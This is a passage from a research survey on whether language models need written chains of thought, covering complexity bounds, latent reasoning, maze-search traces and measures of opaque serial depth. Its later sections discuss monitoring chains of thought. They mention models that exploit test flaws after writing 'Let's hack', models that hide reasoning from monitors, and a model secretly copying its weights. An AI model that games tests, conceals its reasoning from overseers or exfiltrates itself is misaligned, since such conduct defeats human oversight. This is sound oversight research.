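| Loops beat equally many written tokens, for $\log^k n$ steps | TC$^{k-1}$ ≠ TC$^k$ |
| Some polynomial-time problems are inherently serial | NC ≠ P |
| Sampled text beats latent reasoning at approximate counting | Randomised approximation is strictly stronger |

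The third claim does not rely on a conjecture, because parity is a proven example. One pass with constant precision cannot compute the parity of a long input, but a model can compute it by writing the running parity after each bit.

AI systems settled many problems in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but no proof announced by early December appears to have resolved whether TC0 equals NC1 or whether NC equals P. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a proof that the permanent of a matrix (the determinant without its minus signs) needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Merrill and Sabharwal had listed the permanent among the problems that one pass cannot solve, assuming the relevant classes differ. But the new proof does not bear directly on either open question, because it covers only circuits that add and multiply whole numbers or variables, while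 transformers correspond to circuits that work on individual bits. P versus NP also remained open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and an answer to it would not by itself show whether every polynomial-time problem has a fast parallel algorithm.

Widely shared belief is also weaker evidence than it used to be. Since 1999, researchers had derived many hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026. None of the claims in the table relies on it, but an unexpected parallel algorithm could similarly overturn some of them.

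### When can a model do without its chain?

The theory so far is about whether some network could solve a problem. *Ceiling of a Task* examines what an existing network can do without its written reasoning. The *ceiling* is the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on typical inputs. Using typical inputs avoids one weakness of worst-case results, since a problem can be hard in the worst case and still have a ceiling close to 100%.

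If filler text replaces a model's chain, the model's accuracy can be no higher than the ceiling. A constant-depth computation also cannot write convincing substitutes for the chain. If a model scores 100% with its own chains and the ceiling is 1 in 60, the substitutes must differ from those chains by at least 0.98, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. For the same reason, a few latent steps cannot replace a long chain on such a task. Loops can replace it if their number grows with the input, as in Xu and Sato's shuffle experiment.

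The paper tests this on sequences of rotations with 60 possible results, which correspond to the even shuffles of five objects. It puts the accuracy ceiling at 1.7%, the rate expected from guessing. That ceiling would imply that TC0 and NC1 differ, which is only conjectured, so at logarithmic precision it is safer to treat the ceiling as conditional on that conjecture. Small transformers trained to write the running result were right at every sequence length up to 128, but their accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9% when filler replaced the running result.

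Without a chain, deeper networks could track longer sequences. Networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers followed the sequence correctly for about 8, 30 and 110 rotations, even though training gave them the correct result at every position. They tracked more rotations than they had layers, so they were clearly not applying one rotation per layer. But doubling the number of layers only roughly quadrupled the length, whereas perfect pairwise combination would double it with every added layer.

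#### Solutions that training misses

A second kind of sequence also has 60 possible results, but it has a constant-depth solution, so a perfect score is possible. Four-layer networks without a chain did not learn this solution in training. They scored only 25% at length 128, exactly what a network would score if it computed the part of the answer that depends only on counting and guessed the rest.

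Results are mixed on how far training can shorten a chain. In *Ceiling of a Task*, networks that wrote every second result or fewer did no better than guessing. Xu and Sato's networks solved 64 shuffles with 32 tokens. The experiments used different training methods, so the failure in the first does not show that networks need one token per rotation.

Larger models show the same gap between what is possible and what they have learned. Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, got 62% of four-rotation sequences right with its full chain. Without a chain, no Qwen3 model tested exceeded 3%, and they did equally badly on the two kinds of sequence that have constant-depth solutions. A limit that applies only to long inputs also cannot explain failure on four rotations. These models needed their chains because they had not learned to do the task in one pass, whether or not it required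 more than one.

The results on mathematics need the same caution, because nobody knows how high a model could score on those benchmarks without writing out steps. Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the scores of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 82 points on a harder set. The remaining scores measure what these models can solve immediately, which may be well below what a model with the same number of layers could learn to solve that way.

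Other changes to the chain suggest that, by the end, it helps largely because it already contains the answer. When Qwen3-32B kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its chain on the harder set, its accuracy was 13%, 33% and 60%. The kept part already contained the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model could still find the sentence with the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as removing the chain. The order of the sentences therefore seems to matter little once the chain is complete, but these tests don't show whether the model could have written them in any order.

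## Does training language models on written steps limit their reasoning?

The objection to hints also applies to language models trained on written solutions, because a model that copies someone else's steps may never do better than those steps. The debate mixes three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that a model needs written steps because they add serial depth. The second is that the steps a person or a textbook would write are the best ones. The third is that imitating such steps caps a model's performance.

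### Writing out the A* search

The most precise experiments use the A* search algorithm, because a program can check every step. A* looks for a shortest path by repeatedly extending the most promising position it has found so far, which is the position $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n).$$

Here $g(n)$ is the length of the path from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ estimates the remaining distance to the goal. In a maze, $h$ is usually the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. When $h$ never exceeds the true distance, as in this case, A* always returns a shortest path.

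Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, turned runs of A* into text. In their smallest example, a 3 × 3 maze, the search starts at cell (0, 2) and has to reach (1, 0). "Create" adds a cell to the list of candidates, and "close" picks a candidate to extend:

| Step | Cell | $g$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| create, then close | (0, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| create, then close | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
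| create | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| create | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| close | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| create, then close | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |

The path follows: (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). The cell (1, 1) was a candidate that the search never extended.

Some of the transformers learned to write this trace and then the path, while others learned to write only the path. The traces helped most when training data were scarce. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the path-only models became much less accurate, but the trace models did not. The trace models reproduced A*'s run exactly on more than 90% of test mazes, although the runs were thousands of tokens long.

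The results were similar but closer on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. A model with 45 million parameters found an optimal solution to 86.8% of test puzzles when trained without traces and 90.8% when trained with them. A model with 757 million parameters trained without traces reached 92.2%.

Lehnert and colleagues then trained the small Sokoban model to search less. They sampled 32 traces for each training puzzle and kept the shortest one if it led to an optimal solution and was shorter than the original. After three rounds of training on these shorter traces, the model, now called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of test puzzles optimally. On those puzzles, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s. Imitating A* had therefore given the model a starting point that further training could improve on. But A* always finds an optimal solution, and it needs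 some of its extra steps to guarantee that.

### Right answers after invalid steps

A correct path does not show that the trace before it was a valid search. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) built a checker that replays each trace and keeps its own lists of candidate and closed cells. It rejects the whole trace if even one step enters a wall, creates a cell not adjacent to the last closed one, or closes a cell that was never a candidate. It also rejects a trace that implies a different path from the one the model gives.

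Researchers trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells. One model trained on mazes without loops and another on mazes with randomly placed walls. When the models gave a correct path on new mazes of the type they had trained on, their trace of written steps was valid 97.7% of the time for the first model and 81.1% for the second.

Longer searches weakened the link between correct answers and valid traces. A model trained on 50,000 loop-free mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of the traces behind its correct answers were valid. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of the traces behind its correct answers were valid.

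Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that valid traces and correct answers are only loosely connected. This conclusion fits the results on long searches better than those on the familiar loop-free mazes, where 97.7% is high given that one mistake can make a trace invalid. An invalid trace may also have been useful, since a mistake in exploring a dead end need not affect the final path.

#### Traces from the wrong maze

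In their more surprising experiment, they paired each training maze with the trace of a different maze but kept the correct path. The table shows the percentage of correct paths. The caves are open, looping layouts that neither model saw in training.

| Training mazes | Traces | Loop-free | Random walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
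| Loop-free | Swapped | 83.3 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

None of the swapped models' traces were valid, yet these models did at least as well as the others on every layout in the table. The gain over training on paths alone evidently did not come from the information about the maze in the traces.

A trace unrelated to the maze cannot carry intermediate results from one pass of the network to the next, so it works much like filler text and adds no serial depth. The path still adds some depth, because the model writes it one move at a time. Writing traces may also have taught the models general facts about grids, such as which cells are adjacent. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but in either case the models found these paths without depending on the serial steps of A*.

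In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, however, accuracy fell when only some of the traces came from the wrong maze, and recovered when nearly all of them did. A model trained on a mixture of matching and mismatched traces may have trouble learning whether to rely on its trace.

This result does not extend to every task. In *Ceiling of a Task*, replacing the running result with filler reduced accuracy on sequences of rotations to chance. The content of the steps matters when the model has no other way to get the answer, but the model seems to have another way to solve these mazes.

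Trace length was also not a reliable guide to how hard a maze was. The model trained on loop-free mazes wrote longer traces for loop-free mazes that took A* more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was 0.02 on random-wall mazes.

### Taking the steps away

If a model can do without the content of its steps, it may be possible to remove them after they have served their purpose in training. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, did this gradually. To multiply 12 by 34, a model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number reversed. Training then deletes the written steps from the beginning, a few tokens at a time, until only the answer is left. With question $x$, steps $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and answer $y$, the loss after deleting $s$ tokens is

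$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x).$$

The table shows percentage accuracy for GPT-2 Small on multiplication and for Mistral 7B, a larger model, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 38 |
| Written steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Steps gradually removed | 100 | 95 | 99 | 51 |

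On nine-digit numbers, the model that didn't write steps was eleven times as fast as the one that did. Multiplying two numbers is in TC0, so in principle it doesn't require a long serial chain. The steps helped the model learn the task, after which it no longer needed to write them.

An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a model to predict the hidden vectors of a teacher model that wrote out its steps. According to Deng and colleagues, it reached only 10% accuracy on five-digit numbers. With their own method, GPT-2 Small could not drop all its steps on eleven-digit numbers, but with some of them removed it was over 70% accurate and four times as fast. On GSM8K, Phi-3 scored 28% when trained on answers alone, 31% after their method removed the steps, and 74% when it wrote them out.

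#### What replaces the steps?

A model trained to stop writing out its steps might carry them out in successive layers, or it might find a shallower method. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on shuffles of three objects and on finding the remainder when a sum of up to 25 numbers is divided by a fixed number. Four-layer transformers failed when trained on answers alone but succeeded with written steps, and they often still succeeded after those steps were gradually removed. On some tasks a single layer was enough, and for a fixed number of parameters, wide networks did better than deep ones. The networks had therefore not simply moved the written steps into successive layers.

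The shallower method was less reliable. When the test inputs added up to unusually large or small totals, models that wrote their steps stayed accurate, but many of the others did not. In two runs that Tsilivis and colleagues followed closely, accuracy on such inputs fell as training removed more steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues had found the same weakness in transformers that learned parity by counting.

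Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that temporary steps can make a parallel solution learnable. The task is to find whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. If 12 of 25 bits matter, there are about 5.2 million possible subsets, and theorists believe that learning the right one from answers alone is computationally hard. Written steps can give the parity of the first relevant bit, then of the first two, and so on:

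$$z_t = x_{i_1} \oplus x_{i_2} \oplus \dots \oplus x_{i_t},$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each step differs from the last by only one bit, so the network can identify the relevant bits one at a time. The proof shows that a simplified one-layer transformer learns the steps in polynomial time and then gives the answer directly once they are gone. It assumes that the part converting a count into a parity is already in place, which may be why the proven version works on every input and the trained transformers did not.

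Training on serial steps can therefore teach a network a parallel procedure. In this case, the network learned one that training on answers alone had not produced.

### Replacing words with vectors

Another approach keeps the extra passes through the network but drops the words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Coconut feeds the model's last hidden vector back as the next input instead of turning it into a word. Training begins with written steps and gradually replaces them with vectors, one step at a time, starting with the first.

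Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a logic task they designed to require search. ProsQA gives facts such as "every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. Finding the answer requires chaining up to six facts, and many of the other facts don't lead to it. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
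| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut, without starting from written steps | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Gradual removal of steps, without vectors | 21.6 | 95.5 |

On ProsQA, Coconut generated about 14 tokens, compared with 49 for the model that wrote out its steps, and was far more accurate. On GSM8K, it also generated fewer tokens but was less accurate. When its training did not start from written steps, Coconut did no better than a model trained on answers alone, so this form of latent reasoning still depended on written steps.

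#### Can one vector hold several branches?

Hao and colleagues claimed that a single vector can represent several possible next steps, which lets Coconut search them in parallel. To look for this, they made the model switch to words after one or two vectors and recorded the probability of each possible next step. In one example, after the first vector, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to a category called "lempus". After the second, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. Hao and colleagues likened this to breadth-first search.

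A spread of probabilities is weak evidence for such a search, because any model that can't predict the next step with confidence will produce one. A bigger problem is that, on the task meant to require search, gradually removing the steps worked nearly as well without any vectors (last row of the table).

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) confirmed the doubt in *The Illusion of Superposition?* by removing the vectors from trained Coconut models. GPT-2 scored 99.0% on ProsQA with or without them, and three other fine-tuned models lost at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated the models' predictions before the first vector. The models had apparently learned to answer in one pass and then keep that answer through the remaining steps.

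Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. Their vectors gave most weight to the correct next step and some to its alternatives, and without the vectors a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. That drop may exaggerate how much the model needed them, because it had learned to name the first category on the path after one vector, the second after two, and so on. Without vectors, it may have been answering a different question. Width mattered more than depth in these models. With about 15 million parameters, a wide two-layer model scored 96.0% and a narrow twelve-layer model scored 72.4%, as one might expect if each vector has to hold several branches.

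Another method, Soft Thinking, needs no extra training. It averages the vectors of all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. In the model QwQ-32B, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that this average produced almost the same internal vectors as the most likely word alone, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. One word usually had nearly all the probability, so the other words barely changed the average.

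*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites further evidence against parallel search in trained models. In controlled experiments, neither Coconut nor CODI improved when given several valid chains for the same question. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI as training a model to match the hidden vectors of another model that writes its steps. One vector can in principle hold many intermediate results, as Xu and Sato's comparison of written and latent reasoning assumes, but ordinary fine-tuning does not seem to make models use vectors this way.

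### Several attempts at once

A simpler way to reason in parallel is for a model to write several solutions independently and keep one that passes a check. The attempts can run at the same time, so with enough hardware they take little longer than one attempt. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared this method with writing one long chain, in which the model searches for a solution and backs up when it fails.

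The experiments used two games, CountDown and hard Sudoku. In CountDown, the player combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 4, 5 and 7 can make 24 as (7 − 5) × 3 × 4. The Sudoku puzzles had only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. One model trained on the full record of a depth-first search, including its dead ends. The other trained only on the steps of correct solutions, and made several attempts at each puzzle at test time. A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right, which suits games where answers are easy to check.

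With equal computation, independent attempts did better on CountDown and the single search did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to the depth of the search. A CountDown solution needs only three operations, so a fresh attempt takes little computation. A Sudoku attempt has to fill about sixty cells correctly, and a model that can back up does not have to start again after every mistake. Long chains also take disproportionately more computation, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones.

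Parallel computation can also happen inside the network. In *Thoughtbubbles*, Liu, Murty and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that copies the vectors for some words partway through its layers, processes the copies side by side and merges them before predicting the next word. Scores learned from ordinary text, without written steps, determine which vectors are copied or deleted. The model tends to make more copies where the next word is hard to predict.

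A 1.9-billion-parameter version of this network, trained on 20 billion tokens, predicted text better than a standard transformer trained on 40 billion. It matched the standard model on GSM8K, at 31.5%, and scored higher on most other tests, but it scored lower on the ARC-Challenge science questions, at 24.5% against 26.2%. When it was also trained on 40 billion tokens, it did better than the standard model on every measure, though by only 0.6 points on GSM8K.

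Halving the training text does not halve the computation, because the copies can double the number of positions. However, smaller versions also predicted text better than a transformer that copied every word from the start, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. The copies add width rather than depth, which may be why they helped more with predicting text than with multi-step problems. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) reports that other latent methods explore several candidate paths at once and respond sooner without losing quality.

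### When a chain of thought helps and when it hurts

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested whether a written chain helps most on problems with many serial steps. Three models answered questions either with a chain of up to 2,048 tokens or under a limit too short for one (32 tokens for most tasks). The table shows how many percentage points the chain added.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 32B |
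|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

On GSM8K, the larger Qwen model's accuracy without a chain of thought fell from 54.2% on one-step problems to 7.1% on those with seven or more steps. With a chain of thought, it stayed above 91%. Memorised answers don't explain the benefit, because a chain of thought still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 percentage points when the problems had new names and numbers.

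Before analysing the results, Kurtulush predicted that a chain would add noise and so reduce accuracy on exam and science questions, but it did not. The only significant drop was for the smaller Qwen model on code, which Kurtulush does not explain. The comparison does not isolate the effect of serial depth, because models without a chain could still write up to 256 tokens of code. The HumanEval figures also conflict. The larger Qwen model's overall score without a chain was 62.2%, but the breakdown by difficulty implies about 16%.

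The mathematics results are more solid, but they show only that these models need a chain. The problems themselves may not need one, since a long solution isn't necessarily serial. A chain also increases total computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of this increase from that of the extra serial steps. Mistral 7B improved from 38% to 51% on GSM8K without written steps, which shows that training can remove part of the need for a chain.

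### Does imitation cap performance?

Qin and colleagues' CountDown experiment shows most directly that training on written steps can limit a model's performance. The depth-first search that produced the training records solved 57% of puzzles. Models trained to imitate it made mistakes on much the same puzzles, and increasing their size from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not help. Models trained only on correct solutions improved with size and solved many puzzles with far fewer failed attempts than the search.

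The same kind of imitation caused no such problem on Sudoku, where the search solved about 97% of puzzles, far more than any of the models did, and larger models kept improving. Imitation limits a model when the method it copies is weak and the model has nearly mastered it.

Changing the written steps can raise the limit. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies improved the CountDown model, though it still did not outperform the one trained on solutions. Leaving the last step of each search branch unwritten made its performance roughly equal. The model could evidently do that step internally, so writing it out had only lengthened the search.

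#### Rewarding answers instead of steps

Outcome-based reinforcement learning removes the requirement that the model imitate written steps. The model writes its own attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. After this training, Qin and colleagues' backtracking model solved nearly 70% of CountDown puzzles, compared with 57% for the search it had copied. The training used no new puzzles, and the model's searches became less like the original. The cap therefore came from continued imitation, not from learning the steps initially.

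The model trained only on solutions gained less from the same rewards. After training with them, it solved 82 of 200 test puzzles at the first attempt, but before that training it could already solve nearly all of those 82 within 64 attempts. Its attempts also became less varied, so extra attempts helped less. The other model seems to have gained more because it had already learned to search and back up, even from a mediocre example.

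Rewarding a model for correct answers does not necessarily keep its steps valid. In Valmeekam and colleagues' experiment, this training raised the random-wall model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The loop-free model also became more accurate, and about 98% of its traces remained valid. The model trained on swapped random-wall traces improved to 98.5% accuracy but never produced a valid trace.

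The best-known large example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its training skipped worked solutions and rewarded only correct answers and a required format, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek credits hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation more than human annotation. But R1-Zero began as a language model trained on human text, which included plenty of written reasoning.

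R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek rewarded the later model, R1, for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. Human-style steps were still a useful starting point. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained R1 on a small set of examples in a format designed by people, and found that it did better than R1-Zero.

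## What does leaving the steps behind cost in interpretability?

When a network follows the hints for insertion sort, a person can stop it after the third step and check that the 3 points to the 2, because every intermediate variable has a name and a correct value. A network trained only on answers passes vectors of 128 numbers from step to step, and nobody has specified what those numbers should mean. So hints seem to make a network easier to inspect, even where they slow it down.

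However, a predicted hint is informative only if the network uses it. Someone who read only the hints would have misunderstood both the CLRS baseline that sorted many of its lists within a few steps and the breadth-first-search networks that marked nodes too early. The baseline's hints described an insertion sort that it was not running. The breadth-first-search networks had matched every hint in training, but their fault was in hidden vectors that no hint described.

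The discrete networks don't have this problem, because their next step depends only on the rounded states and a few explicit numbers such as distances, so a person can read everything the network carries forward. Hints gave the states their names, but having so few states seems to matter as much. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained discrete networks on breadth-first search without hints, they could still tell what the best ones were doing and why it would fail on deeper graphs.

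Dropping the hints from an ordinary graph network may therefore make it only slightly harder to interpret, since they were an unreliable account of its computation. Dropping the written steps from a language model could be a much greater loss, because developers already use them to catch bad behaviour.

### The case for keeping reasoning in words

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that written reasoning gives developers an unusual opportunity to see what a model intends to do. It proposes that an automated monitor read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, so that developers can block the action or look at it more closely. For example, models that exploit a flaw in a test often write something like "Let's hack" first. Training that rewards only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the model to leave such remarks out.

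A model might reason in words because it has to or only because it tends to. Korbak and colleagues put more weight on the first reason. One forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so any long enough serial computation has to go through the text. People can usually understand that text because models first learn to use words from human writing. If a model only tends to reason in words, further training could remove that tendency.

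Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even a model that has to write something down might write only harmless-looking reasoning and do the rest internally, or use words in ways that people can't decode. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, though they think harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do. An example is a model secretly copying its weights to another computer.

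Korbak and colleagues list several developments that could make chains of thought less informative. More reinforcement learning on answers could make the text drift away from ordinary language, and architectures such as Coconut could let models reason without words. Developers might also train directly on the written steps, and if they reward steps for being short or inoffensive, the text may become a worse guide to how the model reached its decision. In that case, imposing a trajectory would reduce interpretability. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out such training, because it might also make models reason more safely.

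### How much can a model compute between words?

The argument that long reasoning has to appear in the text depends on how much serial computation fits between one word and the next. Counting layers gives only a rough answer, since researchers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead measure *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a model can perform between two points that people can read. They define it as follows:

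1. Write the model's whole run as a circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding them, or applies a function to one number.
2. Mark the points that people can read, such as the words of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer.
3. For each marked point $u$, take the function $f^u$ that computes it from other marked points, and find the shallowest circuit for that function.
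4. Take the greatest of these depths.

In symbols, the opaque serial depth is

$$\max_{u}\ \min_{C}\ \max_{P}\ \mathrm{length}(P),$$

where $C$ runs over the circuits that compute $f^u$ and $P$ over the paths through $C$. The number of gates in $C$ may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the network, which excludes a giant table listing the answer to every input. Because of the minimum, a serial procedure that has a parallel shortcut counts only for the depth of the shortcut.

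Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is not feasible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add up the depth of the operations in the network as built, which gives an upper bound. Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then sets negative results to zero, for a depth of 1 + 1 = 2.
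- The second multiplies four values by weights, adds them in pairs over two rounds and sets negative results to zero, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them, for a depth of 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The same method gives these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Bound for $T$ tokens | Bound at maximum length |
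|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6{,}036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as large. Text length has little effect, since doubling it adds just 8 to the smallest model's bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates such bounds in seconds, though its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand.

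The architecture makes a much bigger difference. In the next table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the length of each vector and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of steps in a latent chain of thought.

| Architecture | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Latent chain of thought | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
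| Unreadable memory kept between queries | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

A standard transformer produces a readable word after every pass, so only one pass counts toward the serial computation hidden between readable outputs. A recurrent network also carries hidden information from each token to the next, which adds a step per token. In a latent chain of thought, the model makes many complete passes with no readable result, and all of them count. If a model the size of Gemma 3 1B reasoned through a thousand such passes, the upper bound on its hidden serial computation would be about 4.5 million steps.

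#### What the bound leaves out

Opaque serial depth sets an upper limit on what a model could compute unseen, but the model may compute far less. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the later layers mostly refined the next-word prediction instead of doing further reasoning steps.

A low bound also allows a lot of hidden parallel computation. The small transformers that tracked a hundred shuffles did so in a single pass, although a person would naturally write them out one at a time. The measure therefore only supports the case for monitoring when a task has no shortcut shallow enough to fit in one pass, and theorists can seldom prove that a task has none.

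The result also depends heavily on which points people count as readable. If people could reliably translate each vector in a latent chain into words, they could mark those vectors as readable, and the depth would fall back to roughly that of one pass. To decide which points count, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the marked points alone, or asking whether training mainly shaped those points to resemble human text. They accept that both methods involve judgement.

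Even when people can read a model's intermediate states, they may not understand its algorithm. When a model writes out its reasoning, the text often shows why one step follows from another. A text diffusion model, which repeatedly revises a whole draft, has a similarly low opaque serial depth if people can read each draft, but the drafts may not show why the model made its changes.

### Deciding in advance what is readable

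In November 2026, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, count a point as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce text, or other media that people understand, at that point.
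- It can output only symbols whose meanings come from that initial training, apart from a few with assigned meanings, such as an end-of-text marker.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those symbols as a different kind of data, such as a code for its own hidden vectors.

They call the longest computation between such points *NLS depth*. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to $10^{26}$ of them. For a standard transformer with text of length $S$, the depth is roughly

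$$L\,(4\lceil \log_2 D\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17).$$

For Gemma 3 1B, they worked out a more exact bound. The 22 layers that attend only to nearby text contribute 73 each, the four that attend to all of it contribute 79 each, and the output contributes 32, for a total of 1,954. This is less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model. Both calculations treat the words as readable, so the difference comes from the more flexible gates and a more efficient circuit. A depth figure is therefore meaningful only when compared with others calculated the same way.

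Sheffield and colleagues also worked out how various changes would affect NLS depth:

| Change to a standard language model | Effect on NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning makes the written steps garbled | None |
| Training gradually removes the written steps | None |
| The model passes information forward through a Mamba layer | Moderate increase |
| The model runs all its layers $k$ times per word | Multiplied by $k$ |
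| The model reasons in $n$ hidden vectors, as in Coconut | Multiplied by about $n$ |
| The model reasons in $n$ invented symbols | Multiplied by about $n$ |

Mamba is recurrent, but its updates can also be computed in parallel, much like the shuffles. Its depth therefore grows much more slowly than a general recurrent network's.

The first two rows show how permissive the rule is. Garbled text still counts as readable, and a model that has learned to multiply without writing its steps has the same depth as before. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because developers can't know before training how legible the text will be. They also worry that if the measure required legible text, developers would train models to write tidy English that misrepresented their reasoning. They therefore recommend reporting NLS depth alongside direct tests of how much a chain of thought reveals.

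The measure can also overstate how much reasoning a model could hide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, repeatedly rescales small sets of 16 numbers, which adds 200 to its depth in each of 61 layers, or 12,200 in total. These operations have no learned parameters and are too simple to contain hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

NLS depth grows slowly under the current approach to building language models. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active at once. If past trends continue, it will double every three to four years. Switching to latent reasoning could increase it far more in a single step.

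A smaller jump may already have happened. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a substantially less monitorable chain of thought than its predecessors, and some reports suggest that it uses a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They don't claim to know that depth caused the drop in monitorability.

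### Do written steps report the real computation?

Low opaque depth is of little use if the written steps don't match what the model did. The maze-solving transformers show that this can happen, since they found correct paths after writing invalid search traces. But those were small models trained from scratch to produce traces in a fixed format, so they are weak evidence of how often a large model's ordinary reasoning is misleading.

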